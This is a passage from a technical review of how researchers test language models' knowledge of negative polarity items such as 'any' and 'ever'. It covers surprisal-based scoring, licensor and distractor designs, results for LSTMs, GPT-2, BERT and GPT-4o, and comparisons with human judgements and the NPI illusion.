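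Rare words reduce accuracy much less when both sentences contain them. In *FreqBLiMP*, the log-probability per word of the acceptable sentences was on average 2.58 lower with the rarest vocabulary than with the most common. Yet accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower with very rare words than with common ones, depending on the model.

A difference-in-differences measure uses all four sentences. It takes the advantage of "any" over a control word, here "the", in each context, and subtracts one from the other:

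```
DiD = [LP(scarcely, any) − LP(scarcely, the)] − [LP(already, any) − LP(already, the)]
    = [−33.5 − (−33.0)] − [−30.0 − (−24.0)]
    = −0.5 + 6.0
    = 5.5
```

The contribution of "scarcely" appears in both terms of the first bracket, so it cancels, as does the small difference at "eaten". The model's general preference for "the" over "any" cancels between the brackets, as does the difference in how well "bread" follows each of them. The result measures how much the adverb changes the model's choice between "any" and "the".

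A positive result still doesn't show that the licensor made the NPI more probable. In the example, 4.0 of the 5.5 points come from "any" being more probable after "scarcely eaten", and the other 1.5 from "the" being less probable there. A model would get the same score if "any" were equally probable in both contexts and "the" were 5.5 points less probable after "scarcely eaten".

This problem also arises in research on questions such as "What did the count buy?", where the measure tests whether a model connects "what" with the missing object. *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019) reports typical values of about 4 bits for simple clauses. *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019) drops the combined number and reports its two halves separately, because almost all of the effect might come from one of them. Another solution, in *Evaluating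 The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance* (2025), is to count a success only if the simple difference in the key condition is also positive. For NPIs, the equivalent precaution is to report the change in the NPI's own probability next to the combined score.

### "Any" and "some", with and without "not"

Jumelet and Hupkes had the four sentences that such a measure needs, "Bill did (not) buy any/some books", but compared them two at a time. They used a two-layer LSTM that other researchers had trained, and computed perplexity only up to and including "any" or "some" so that later words such as "books" wouldn't affect it. They also recorded the probability of "any" or "some" given the words before it.

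They expected four inequalities to hold:

| Expected to have the lower perplexity | Expected to have the higher perplexity | By perplexity | By the probability of "any" or "some" |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not buy any | \*did buy any | held | held, more clearly |
| did buy some | did not buy some | failed | held in 69.9% of cases |
| did not buy any | did not buy some | held | held, more clearly |
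| did buy some | \*did buy any | held in 82.7% of cases | held in 80.9% of cases |

The failure has two likely causes. First, perplexity includes a penalty for the rewriting itself. Scoring only "some" removed that penalty, and the expected preference appeared. Second, "Bill did not buy some books" can be acceptable, for example if "some" means little more than "a few".

The last inequality is better evidence than the first, because both of its sentences lack "not". The version with "some" usually had a lower perplexity than the version with "any", even though the original sentence contained "any". The model also penalized "any" without "not" more than "some" with "not". "Did buy any" had a lower perplexity than "did not buy some" in only 3.6% of cases.

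These preferences weakened as the distance between the licensor and the NPI grew. Short distances made up most of the corpus, so they influenced the averages most. Jumelet and Hupkes suggest checking whether people's judgements weaken in the same way. Güven and colleagues tested newer models and found that accuracy fell with distance in all of them, although the correlation was weaker in larger ones.

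### Scoring only the NPI

In 2021, Jumelet and colleagues dropped whole-sentence scores. They trained five LSTMs, each from a different random starting point, on over 90 million tokens from Wikipedia articles that editors had rated good or featured. Each model had two layers and 71 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and went through the text 40 times. The models were tiny by current standards, but the researchers knew exactly what text they had been exposed to.

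For their second experiment, they used the sentences that Warstadt, Cao and colleagues had generated from templates, and tested this inequality:

```
P(NPI | h↓) > P(NPI | h↑)
```

Here h↓ is the hidden state just before the NPI in a downward-entailing context, and h↑ is the hidden state at the same point in the matching sentence without a licensor. For a simple question, the inequality is P(ever | Did the boy) > P(ever | The boy did). A whole-sentence score would also include the probability of "the" after "Did" and of "boy" after "The", which have nothing to do with NPIs.

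| Environment | Contrast | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "no" | No teacher / Some teacher | 93% |
| adverbs | rarely / sometimes | 88% |
| embedded questions | wonder whether / say that | 85% |
| "only" | Only the boys / Even the boys | 84% |
| "not" | was not saying / was really saying | 82% |
| conditionals | If the dancers / While the dancers | 80% |
| quantifiers | Every senator who / Some senator who | 79% |
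| superlatives | the oldest dish that / the old dish that | 76% |
| simple questions | Did the boy / The boy did | 72% |

Every result is well above the 50% expected from guessing. Simple questions have the lowest accuracy. They are the only environment in the table where the two contexts contain exactly the same words, so the model has to rely on word order. The figures for quantifiers and conditionals are hard to interpret because English speakers often disagreed with the labels on those sentences.

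Earlier studies reported that LSTMs performed below chance on NPIs. Jumelet and colleagues suggest that this "might in part be due to" scoring whole sentences rather than the NPI. The invented example shows how that could happen, and the explanation fits Marvin and Linzen's study, which compared whole sentences. It fits less well with the other study Jumelet and colleagues cite, *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020), which compares surprisal at particular points in the sentence. Most of that study's tests require several inequalities to hold at once, so random guessing would succeed less than half the time.

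The unacceptable sentences also differed. Marvin and Linzen's contained a licensor in the wrong structural position, while those of Jumelet and colleagues contained no licensor, so a model could reject them simply by detecting its absence. Separating the effect of scoring from the effect of the sentences would require scoring the same model on the same pairs in both ways.

### When the cost comes after the NPI

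Scoring only the NPI works only if the model already has enough information at that word to treat it as unacceptable. Tang found that this isn't always true in Mandarin. The word "shénme" usually means "what" but can mean "something" in certain contexts. The main study used a difference-in-differences over whole sentences, with "those things" as the control and a plain statement as the baseline. Every statement ended with "and then went home".

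For a follow-up experiment on the models' internal activations, Tang at first scored only the object ("shénme dōngxi", literally "what thing"). These scores missed most of the Mandarin effect, and their within-model correlations with the whole-sentence measure ranged from 0.57 to 0.89. "Zhāng Wěi zuótiān mǎi le shénme dōngxi" (literally "Zhang Wei yesterday bought what thing") is a good question, "What did Zhang Wei buy yesterday?", so nothing makes the object improbable at that point. The sentence becomes clearly a statement only when it continues with "and then went home", so the lower probability shows up on the later words.

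The measure was even less useful for yes-no questions. Mandarin marks them with a particle at the end, so the question is identical to the baseline statement up to the object, and the measure had to be zero whatever the model had learned.

After inspecting the first model's results, Tang changed the measure to include the continuation as well as the object, and reran all the models. The correlation with the whole-sentence measure rose to at least 0.90. Tang notes that the higher correlation isn't independent confirmation, because the two measures now score the same words.

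English can have the same problem. "\*She talked to anyone at noon yesterday" is unacceptable, but "She talked to anyone who would listen" is fine, so the words up to "anyone" don't determine whether the sentence will be acceptable. A sensible compromise is to start scoring at the NPI, which leaves out the low probability of a rare licensor, and to continue until no later words could make the sentence acceptable.

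### What a preference assumes

All of these methods treat a higher probability as a sign of acceptability, although many other things affect probability. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, set out when the inference is justified. In their model of how text arises, a writer has a message m and usually expresses it grammatically (g = 1), but sometimes makes an error (g = 0). The probability of a string of words s is then a sum over all the possibilities:

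```
P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)
```

Let ε be the small probability of making an error, and K the number of different errors the writer could make. The grammatical sentence for the message m has probability of about (1 − ε) · P(m). A version with one particular error has probability of about ε · (1 − ε) · P(m) / K. Dividing the first by the second gives K/ε, and P(m) cancels. If writers make an error in one message in a hundred, and there are 100 possible errors, the grammatical sentence is 10,000 times as probable, however strange the message is.

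The cancellation works only if both strings express the same message and the bad one contains only one error. Hu and colleagues give "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "\*He went to the store herself" as a pair that violates these conditions. Sentences about "he" are far more common than sentences about anyone called Cordelia, so a good language model could well assign a higher probability to the ungrammatical sentence.

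Many NPI pairs do not meet this standard. The closest acceptable sentence to "\*Bill had already eaten any bread" is probably "Bill had already eaten some bread", which means nearly the opposite of "Bill had scarcely eaten any bread". Replacing or deleting a licensor nearly always changes the message like this, whereas changing "cats annoy" to "cats annoys" does not. Replacing the NPI instead, for example "ever" with "often", keeps the negation, but then the frequencies of those two words affect the probabilities. The change in meaning is a good reason to use four sentences. The two sentences with "the bread" differ in meaning in much the same way as the two with "any bread", so most of that difference cancels too.

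### Why there is no passing probability

A threshold on whole-sentence probability can't separate acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. Suppose an ungrammatical string has probability p, which is above zero because language models give every string some probability. The probabilities of all strings add up to at most 1, so no more than 1/p strings can be at least as probable as this one. But grammatical sentences have no maximum length, so there are infinitely many of them, and all but a finite number must be less probable than the ungrammatical string.

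The probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlap even when the sentences are short. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2 gives "\*The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about more than one moon. They also pooled the sentences from five English datasets and measured how well the scores of GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B separated the grammatical from the ungrammatical. Their measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. It never exceeded 0.75, where 0.5 means no separation. On matched pairs, the same models gave the grammatical sentence the higher score about 80% of the time.

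Correcting for length and word frequency helps only a little. One such correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR), which subtracts the log of each word's overall frequency and then averages over the sentence:

```
SLOR(s) = (1/n) · Σ [log P(wᵢ | w₁ ... wᵢ₋₁) − log P(wᵢ)]
```

In the invented example, this would offset much of the drop in score caused by "scarcely". SLOR and mean log-probability separated the sentences better than the other scores Hu and colleagues tried, but 0.75 is the maximum for these as well.

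Critics such as Leivada and colleagues see the lack of a threshold as evidence against the models, since people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another. Hu and colleagues reply that even a model that has learned the grammar should show this overlap, because probability also reflects how likely the message is. They seem right about what probabilities can reveal, but they don't show that the models could judge single sentences in some other way. Researchers could ask the models directly, but a model may know the grammar and still be bad at answering questions about it.

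## Testing whether the licensor is in the right structural position

Many of the pairs described so far differ in whether the sentence contains a licensor at all, so a model can pass them by checking only for an earlier negative word. To test whether a model also uses structure, researchers add a distractor, a negative word placed where it cannot license the NPI. In "\*The managers that respected no guard have had any luck", "no" comes before "any" but is inside the relative clause, so it doesn't c-command "any".

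### Crossing a licensor with a distractor

The full design has four sentences, because the main subject and the noun phrase inside the relative clause can each begin with "no" or "the". The table shows the surprisal of "any", in bits, that three kinds of model would produce. The numbers are invented, and only the pattern matters.

| Sentence | Structural rule | Any earlier negative word will do | No knowledge |
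|---|---|---|---|
| Licensor only: No managers that respected the guard have had any luck. | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Distractor only: \*The managers that respected no guard have had any luck. | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Neither: \*The managers that respected the guard have had any luck. | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Both: No managers that respected no guard have had any luck. | 4 | 4 | 7 |

Two differences capture most of the pattern:

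```
licensor effect   = S(neither) − S(licensor only)
distractor effect = S(neither) − S(distractor only)
```

For a model that has learned the structural rule, the licensor effect is 6 bits and the distractor effect is 0. For a model that treats every earlier negative word as a licensor, both effects are 6 bits, and for a model with no knowledge of NPIs, both are 0. The sentence with two negative words shows whether the licensor still makes "any" more probable when a distractor is present. It would also detect a model that adds up negative words, because "any" would be more probable after two than after one.

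The licensor is eight positions before "any", too far for a 5-gram model to use, but the distractor is only four positions before it. Short-range word counts would therefore favor the wrong sentence, if they favored either.

### Results from LSTMs and GPT-2

Most published results for these contrasts are from 2018 to 2020, when the models were tiny by current standards. In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Marvin and Linzen used only two of the four sentences, pairing a licensor-only sentence with a distractor-only one. They also tested simpler pairs with no relative clause. They trained a 5-gram model and two LSTMs on 90 million words of Wikipedia. One of the LSTMs also learned to predict a detailed grammatical label for each word.

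| Pair | LSTM | LSTM with grammatical labels | 5-gram | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No students have ever lived here. / \*Most students have ever lived here. | 40% | 48% | 6% | 98% |
| No authors that the security guards like have ever been famous. / \*The authors that no security guards like have ever been famous. | 41% | 73% | 60% | 81% |

The LSTM did as badly on the simple pairs as on those with a distractor. A distractor can't explain its failure on the simple pairs, because sentences such as "\*Most students have ever lived here" contain no negative word. Scoring whole sentences probably explains at least part of that failure. "No students" is presumably a rarer string than "most students", which would lower the grammatical sentence's score and also explain why the 5-gram model nearly always chose the wrong sentence. The LSTM's word-by-word probabilities suggest that it did distinguish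 the two sentences at "ever", but by too little to outweigh the earlier words.

The LSTM with grammatical labels did better, at 73%, but some of that score may have nothing to do with NPIs. The 5-gram model couldn't connect "no" with "ever", yet it got 60% on the same pairs because strings such as "that the" are more common than "that no". Marvin and Linzen considered their NPI pairs less successful than their agreement pairs for this reason.

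Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects*, avoided the problem by measuring surprisal only at the NPI. They wrote 26 sets of four sentences like "\*The bill that no senator likes has ever found support in the senate", with versions for "ever" and "any". They tested two existing LSTMs, one trained on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia and the other on the much larger One Billion Word Benchmark. A licensor lowered surprisal in both models for both NPIs, so the models had learned that negative words and NPIs tend to occur together. But a distractor also lowered surprisal in every case, although a structural rule predicts no change. Futrell and colleagues concluded that neither model had learned the licensing conditions. Jumelet and Hupkes, who looked for scope in an LSTM's hidden states, reached a more optimistic conclusion.

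In these sentences the distractor is always closer to the NPI than the licensor is. If an LSTM had learned the structural rule imperfectly and its memory of early words had faded, its distractor effect could therefore be as large as its licensor effect.

A Japanese experiment in the same study reversed the order of licensor and NPI. The NPI "shika" means roughly "only" and needs a negative verb later in the same clause. Futrell and colleagues trained an LSTM on Japanese Wikipedia and tested it on 83 simple sentences and 2,218 with an embedded clause. After "shika", the model correctly gave negative verbs a higher probability. But when "shika" was in an embedded clause with an affirmative verb, the model then gave negative verbs a higher probability in the main clause, where they could not license "shika". So the LSTMs made clause-boundary errors whether the licensor or the NPI came first.

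A plain language model has to work out sentence structure from strings of words. In *Structural Supervision Improves Learning of Non-Local Grammatical Dependencies*, Wilcox, Qian and colleagues (2019) tested whether supplying that structure in training helps. They trained three models on the same 950,000 tokens of newspaper text. The first was an ordinary LSTM. The second was a recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG), which builds a parse tree as it predicts words. When the RNNG closes a phrase, it replaces the contents with a single vector, so a long subject such as "No senator that supported the measure" becomes one unit next to the verb. The third, the ActionLSTM, predicted the same tree-building steps but did not merge phrases.

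On 27 sets of four sentences, both models trained on trees showed licensor and distractor effects for "ever" and "any". The LSTM showed both effects for "ever" but neither for "any". Wilcox and colleagues then checked how often the NPI was more probable with only a licensor than with only a distractor. For "ever", the RNNG reached 85% and the ActionLSTM 88%, both significantly better than the LSTM. The benefit therefore seems to come from training on trees rather than from merging phrases. For "any", no model did significantly better than guessing, even though the training text contained 727 instances of "any" and only 123 of "ever". The researchers suspect that free-choice "any" made the restriction harder to learn.

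In 2020, *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* turned the four-sentence design into a strict test. A model passes a set only if all three of these inequalities hold:

```
P(NPI | licensor only) > P(NPI | neither)
P(NPI | both)          > P(NPI | distractor only)
P(NPI | licensor only) > P(NPI | distractor only)
```

Four probabilities can be ordered in 24 ways, and 5 of those satisfy all three conditions, so a model that ordered them at random would pass 20.8% of the time. (The paper gives the figure as 5/32, or 15.6%.) The four groups of test sets covered "any" and "ever" with two kinds of relative clause ("that respected no guard" and "that no guard respected").

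A model can meet this strict criterion even if a distractor also lowers the NPI's surprisal. Suppose a licensor lowers it by L bits and a distractor by D bits, and the two effects add up when both are present. The three inequalities then reduce to L > 0 and L > D. A model with L = 6 and D = 5 would pass every time, although a distractor would lower surprisal nearly as much as a licensor. A pass shows that position makes a difference, but the size of D has to be reported separately.

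Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, who ran these tests, pooled the results with those for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", which also depend on an earlier word in the right position. The two LSTMs that Futrell and colleagues had used did poorly on the pooled tests, as did most of the models trained for the study on 1 to 42 million tokens. The standard GPT-2 and its larger version, GPT-2-XL, both trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, did best. Architecture made little difference among the models trained for the study, which included an RNNG. This is hard to reconcile with the advantage Wilcox and colleagues found, although pooling NPIs with reflexives may have hidden a difference.

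### Newer transformers

There is much more evidence on whether models from 2025 and 2026 detect a missing licensor than on whether they detect a misplaced one. The multilingual models that Güven and colleagues tested were nearly always right on English pairs. But none of the benchmark's edits moves a negative word into a relative clause, so a model that treated any earlier negative word as a licensor could score very well.

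*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests OLMo-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 on BLiMP and on SyntaxGym, a collection of grammatical test sets. Some of the test sentences have misplaced licensors. However, the paper's main results average over many constructions, and it scores the SyntaxGym sentences one at a time, without comparing the matched versions, so a high average can hide a failure on scope.

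Results for separate sets show that a model can fail in this way and still score almost perfectly on other NPI pairs. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports these accuracies for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o judgements on three of BLiMP's NPI sets. The human figures come from BLiMP.

| Difference between the sentences | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| "also" or "ever", with no licensor | 96.0% | 100.0% | 98% |
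| position of "not" | 70.7% | 80.3% | 81% |
| position of "only" | 53.3% | 52.0% | 72% |

GPT-4o matched individual people on "not" but scored close to chance on "only". A partial preference for nearby licensors would produce a difference in this direction, since it helps on the "not" pairs and hurts on the "only" pairs. A special difficulty with "only", which people also found harder, would do the same.

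GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable, so its 52% does not indicate how well they would do. Testing them would take little work because the test sentences already exist.

### The same mistake in people

People also show distractor effects, so such an effect in a model does not by itself show that the model lacks the rule. In a typical experiment, native speakers read a sentence rapidly, one word at a time, and then quickly judge whether it was acceptable. They accept "\*The authors that no critics recommended have ever received acknowledgment" more often than the same sentence with "the critics", although neither has a licensor for "ever". Psycholinguists call this the NPI illusion.

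The illusion also appears in reading times and brain recordings. In *Noisy memory encoding explains negative polarity illusions*, Zhang and Gibson (2026) review studies in which people spent less time on "ever" when the relative clause contained "no". In recordings of electrical activity from the scalp, this distractor reduced the N400, a response that is usually larger for unexpected words. But compared with the properly licensed version, "ever" still produced a P600, a later response often linked to grammatical violations. So people's brains seem to register the error even though the distractor makes the word easier to process.

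Two limits on the illusion matter for comparisons with models. It disappears for the standard sentences with "no" and "the" when people have unlimited time to judge them. It also seems to require a negative quantifier such as "no" or "few". Experiments have generally found no illusion when the relative clause contains "not" or "never", as in "that some critics did not recommend".

Psychologists have offered several explanations. One is that a reader who reaches "ever" searches memory for a negative word and sometimes retrieves "no", even though it is in the wrong position. Zhang and Gibson object that this doesn't readily explain why "not" and "never" have no such effect. Another is that readers infer a contrast. If the authors that no critics recommended have received acknowledgment, perhaps the authors that some critics recommended have not, and that unspoken negative thought licenses "ever".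 This explanation has the same weakness, since "not" should prompt a similar contrast. A third is that readers mentally move the relative clause to a higher position, from which "no" could license "ever". This correctly predicts that the effect is limited to quantifiers, but Zhang and Gibson want independent evidence that readers perform such an operation.

### The noisy-memory account

Zhang and Gibson propose that the reader knows the rule but misremembers the sentence. In a complicated sentence, short, predictable words such as "the" and "no" are easy to forget, and the reader reconstructs them from what is likely. If "the" and "no" change places, "The authors that no critics recommended" becomes "No authors that the critics recommended", after which "ever" is acceptable. Time pressure makes the memory worse and the illusion stronger. "Not" can't swap with "the" because it can't stand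 in the same position.

The account makes the new prediction that more similar words should be easier to swap and so should produce a stronger illusion. Zhang and Gibson tested this in six experiments, each with data from roughly 50 people, who rated sentences from 1 to 7 with no time limit. They measured how similar two words are by comparing the vectors that three language-processing models assign to them. The similarity was 0.83 for "few" and "many", 0.72 for "few" and "most", and 0.52 for "no" and "the".

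In the table, a positive effect means people rated the distractor sentence higher than its control, which has no negative word. The effects are on the statistical model's underlying scale, not in rating points.

| Main subject / relative clause | Illusion effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| many authors / few critics | 0.39 | 0.15 to 0.63 |
| most authors / few critics | 0.24 | 0.01 to 0.46 |
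| all authors / few critics | 0.21 | −0.01 to 0.43 |
| the authors / few critics | 0.12 | −0.11 to 0.35 |
| all authors / no critics | 0.02 | −0.19 to 0.23 |
| many authors / no critics | 0.01 | −0.22 to 0.25 |

The standard pair of "the" and "no", which every experiment included for comparison, never produced a clear illusion. In three of the six experiments, people rated sentences with this pair clearly below the control. So an illusion can persist even when people have unlimited time to rate the sentences, but only with certain words.

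Similarity and illusion strength correlated at 0.88 across the seven pairs, as predicted. But all four pairs with "few" had larger effects than any pair with "no", so part of the correlation may reflect something about "few" itself. The best evidence that similarity matters is that the two most similar pairs with "few" had the two largest effects. A more decisive test would need more negative words, each paired with both similar and dissimilar partners.

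### Looking for the illusion in BERT and GPT

Warstadt, Cao and colleagues found that BERT's results on scope depend on how researchers test it. Studies of the illusion have also produced conflicting results. In a conference abstract, *BERT, a deep-learning language model, learns NPI licensing*, Shin and Song reported that BERT was immune to the illusion. In their results, "no" in the relative clause gave BERT no advantage over "the".

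Shin, Yi and Song (2023), in *Investigating a neural language model's replicability of psycholinguistic experiments*, reached a different conclusion from an earlier study by two of them. They took 150 sets of three sentences from a human experiment, replaced "ever" with a mask, and measured the surprisal of "ever" in that position. The average was 1.30 with a licensor, 10.6 with a distractor and 12.2 with neither. All the differences were significant, so the distractor lowered surprisal a little. The pattern was different in a control experiment with "often" in place of "ever", which suggests that the results for "ever" are not just a general effect of having "no" in the sentence.

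The later study also shows that results from the same model can support both conclusions, depending on the measure. When the researchers left "ever" in place and masked the word at the start of the relative clause's subject, "no" had a surprisal of 9.03 and "the" only 2.62. BERT thus gave the distractor "no" a much lower probability than "the", which is evidence against an illusion. But "the" is far more common than "no" in general, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for an illusion from the surprisal of "ever".

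*Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (Zhang, Gibson and Davis, 2023) tested BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3 on 32 sets of sentences like "\*The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear". It also varied the negative word in the relative clause. The table shows how many of the four models had a significant distractor effect.

| Distractor | People | Models, by surprisal of "ever" | Models, by perplexity of the sentence |
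|---|---|---|---|
| "no" | illusion under time pressure | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| "never" | no illusion | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| "did not" | no illusion | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| "didn't" | no illusion | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Zhang and colleagues were surprised that the two measures disagreed and did not explain why. The disagreement likely arises because perplexity includes the distractor itself. "No villager" is a less common string than "the villager", while the predictable pieces of "didn't" may lower the average surprisal per word. The surprisal column is therefore the better measure, and by that measure the models behaved like people with three of the four distractors.

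### Three explanations of a distractor effect

A model that shows a distractor effect may lack the structural rule and accept any earlier negative word. It may have the rule but sometimes apply it wrongly, for example by misjudging where the relative clause ends. Or it may make the kind of error that people make. According to the noisy-memory account, people also err by applying a correct rule wrongly, but their errors follow a distinctive pattern that depends on which words they could have swapped in memory.

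The size of a distractor's effect helps show whether a model lacks the structural rule or applies it imperfectly. If a model has learned only that a negative word must come earlier, a distractor should lower surprisal about as much as a licensor does. This roughly describes the early LSTMs. According to Wilcox and colleagues' summary of the results, distractors lowered surprisal at least as much as licensors did. For BERT, by contrast, the 2023 study found that a licensor lowered the surprisal of "ever" by 10.9 and a distractor by only 1.6.

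Even that comparison exaggerates how often BERT would have to go wrong. Suppose that it treats the distractor as a true licensor in a fraction ε of cases and otherwise ignores it:

```
P(ever | distractor) = ε · P(ever | licensor) + (1 − ε) · P(ever | neither)
```

With the average surprisals, this equation gives an ε of about 1 in 940 if the logarithms are base 2, or about 1 in 14,000 if they are natural. The calculation is rough, because it treats averages over 150 sentences as if they came from one. But it shows that a statistically reliable distractor effect in surprisal is compatible with a model that almost always gets the structure right. Surprisal can reveal small changes in tiny probabilities that a person's yes-or-no judgement would not.

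A small effect could also come from a leftover association between "no" and "ever" that is unrelated to scope. To check, a researcher could put "no" in a separate earlier sentence, at the same distance from "ever". An association would still raise the probability of "ever" there, but misjudging where a relative clause ends or mixing up "no" with the main subject's "the" could not.

Identifying a human-like error requires changing the words and keeping the structure fixed:

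| Change to the sentence | Any earlier negative word will do | Clause boundary misjudged | Human-like swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "never" or "didn't" instead of "no" in the relative clause | effect remains | effect remains | effect disappears |
| "many ... few" instead of "the ... no" | no stronger | no stronger | stronger |

Zhang and colleagues' results already cover the first row, and none of the three explanations fits them completely. "Did not" and "didn't" had no significant effect on the surprisal of "ever", which counts against a rule that accepts every negative word. But "never" did have an effect, and this is evidence against a fully human-like error. With only 32 sets of sentences, though, the study could have missed a small effect of "did not".

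The second row would be the more informative test because it predicts a stronger effect in a particular place, and human ratings now exist for comparison. The measure should be the distractor effect as a share of the licensor effect for the same pair of words, since "few" may be a weaker licensor than "no". A match would show only that the behavior is similar. A transformer's attention has direct access to every earlier word, so if the model confuses "many" and "few", the cause is unlikely to be a loss of information about which came first.

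## Comparing models with human judgements

The labels on most test sentences come from linguists or from a theory, and a model that disagrees with them is marked wrong. But people also disagree with the labels, and they do so systematically. If people find "any" more acceptable in one licensing environment than in another, a model trained on what people write will probably show the same difference. Scoring against yes-or-no labels gives the model no credit for matching human judgements in this way, and may penalize it.

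### The inferences people accept

Chemla (2014), in *Logic in Grammar*, describes a 2011 study of this pattern by Chemla, Homer and Rothschild. Two groups of 24 people rated sentences about aliens who had arrived on Earth, a cover story that kept their beliefs about the real world from affecting their answers. In one task, they rated how natural a sentence such as "Each alien has any talent for music" sounded, with the same sentence without "any" shown above it. In another, they rated how strongly "Each alien who has tasted smoked salmon is hairy" followed from "Each alien who has tasted salmon is hairy", as well as inferences in the opposite direction.

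People often missed logically valid inferences. *Transformers in the loop* (Bylinina and Tikhonov, 2021) reports from this study that people perceived "no" as downward-entailing only 72% of the time, and "at most" 56% of the time. "Less than" and "at most" can express the same condition, but the rates at which people accepted downward inferences with them differed by 11%.

On average, ratings of downward inferences accounted for 28% of the variation in how acceptable people found the NPI. Ratings of upward inferences accounted for 23%, and the two together for 45%. NPIs sounded better where the upward inference seemed weaker. So people seem to accept an NPI to the extent that they perceive its context as downward-entailing and not upward-entailing. This would explain why NPIs are partly acceptable after "exactly 12 aliens", which supports neither kind of inference.

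Chemla also compared each person's NPI ratings with their own inference ratings and with those of every other participant. The person's own inference ratings gave the better fit in more than 59% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The advantage is reliable but modest, which suggests that speakers largely share the same misperceptions.

### How an NPI changes an inference

The influence also runs the other way, from polarity items to judgments about inference. In *The influence of polarity items on inferential judgments*, Denić, Homer and colleagues (2021) ran four online experiments with 64 to 92 people each. Participants filled in a bar from 0 to 100% to show how naturally one sentence followed from another. The table shows the average ratings for four types of context. "Birds to doves" is the downward inference, from general to specific.

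| Type of context | Example | Birds to doves | Doves to birds | Valid inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| upward-entailing | Every alien saw birds. | 30.4% | 87.2% | doves to birds |
| downward-entailing | No alien saw birds. | 78.4% | 33.8% | birds to doves |
| neither | Exactly 12 aliens saw birds. | 28.5% | 43.8% | none |
| two negative expressions | Every alien who did not see birds is hairy. | 40.9% | 55.6% | doves to birds |

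These figures probably overstate people's performance slightly, because Denić and colleagues excluded participants who didn't distinguish the first two types of context. Even so, people had great trouble with the last type. Anyone who saw no birds saw no doves, so if every alien who did not see doves is hairy, every alien who did not see birds must be hairy too. The whole sentence is therefore upward-entailing, but people rated this valid inference much lower than the valid inferences from simple upward-entailing sentences.

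Adding "any" to the first sentence changed the ratings most clearly in the "exactly 12" and "only 12" contexts. Across the four experiments combined, the average rating fell from 45.4% to 39.7% for "doves to birds" and rose from 27.8% to 29.2% for "birds to doves". Neither inference is valid, so "any" made people more accurate about the first and less accurate about the second. The word seems to have made the context feel more negative without improving people's reasoning.

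*The effect of negative polarity items on inference verification*, by Szabolcsi, Bott and McElree, found no such benefit from NPIs. Denić and colleagues point out that this earlier study used simple downward-entailing contexts, in which people's ratings of the inferences may already be near their maximum.

It's less clear why "any" has this effect. People may have to work out what a context entails before they can accept an NPI in it, and that work may carry over to the inference task. "Any birds" may also have a slightly broader meaning than "birds", one that includes unusual birds. Or people may have learned that "any" tends to occur in negative contexts. Denić and colleagues leave all three possibilities open. The last is especially relevant to language models, which could learn the same association from text.

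### Why a theory can be the wrong answer key

These findings affect how researchers should score a model. If a model gives "any" a higher probability under "no" than under "at most", the human ratings suggest that it has learned something true about English speakers. The same difference would look like an imperfection under Ladusaw's condition, which treats both expressions as licensors.

For some words, even the logical classification is uncertain. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) notes that semanticists still disagree about "only" and "many". "Many" can mean a large number or a large proportion. "Many tall students left" entails "Many students left" on the first meaning but not on the second, because tall students may be a small share of all students.

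The wider context can also affect whether people accept "any". Alexandropoulou, Bylinina and Nouwen tested this in environments that are not downward-entailing. Contextual reasoning affected judgements under quantifiers that allow inference in neither direction, but not under upward-entailing ones, and results varied among the quantifiers that allow neither. A label for an isolated sentence with "exactly" may therefore be wrong in some conversations.

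Human ratings are also an imperfect standard, because people make errors, such as the NPI illusion, on sentences with misplaced licensors. A model doesn't need to copy these errors if the researcher wants to know whether it has learned the rules of English, but they are relevant if the question is whether it behaves like a speaker.

### BERT and GPT-2 in twelve contexts

Bylinina and Tikhonov directly compared models with people. They collected sentences containing "any" from Wikipedia and books on Project Gutenberg. In 3,844 of them, a negated verb came before "any" and a plural noun, and the researchers made an affirmative version of each. In another 330, the subject was "nobody" or "no one", which they changed to "somebody" or "someone".

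To test more contexts, they also generated sentences by combining 100 common nouns and 100 common verbs in the pattern "A girl crossed a road". This gave 990,000 sentences, many of them nonsense, such as "A record put an air". They kept the 20,000 with the lowest perplexity under GPT-2. They then changed each object to a plural with "any", such as "any roads", and made twelve versions of each sentence, from "A girl didn't cross any roads" to "Exactly 5 girls crossed any roads".

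BERT's score was the probability it assigned to "any" when that word was masked. GPT-2's score was how much the perplexity of a sentence such as "Few girls crossed roads" rose when "any" was added, adjusted for length. Contexts were then compared in pairs by counting how often "any" scored better in each one.

In the natural sentences, negation beat the affirmative version 97.2% of the time for both models. "Nobody" and "no one" beat "somebody" and "someone" 98.3% of the time for BERT and 97.0% for GPT-2. For the generated sentences, Bylinina and Tikhonov took their predictions from five studies of people's inferences and NPI judgements:

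| Predicted to be better for "any" | Predicted to be worse | Does simple downward entailment predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | plain affirmative | yes |
| "no", "few", "fewer than", "at most" | "some", "many", "more than", "at least", respectively | yes |
| "few", "fewer than", "at most" | "exactly", "between" | yes |
| "not", "no" | "few", "fewer than", "at most" | no |
| "fewer than" | "at most" | no |
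| "exactly" | "between" | no |

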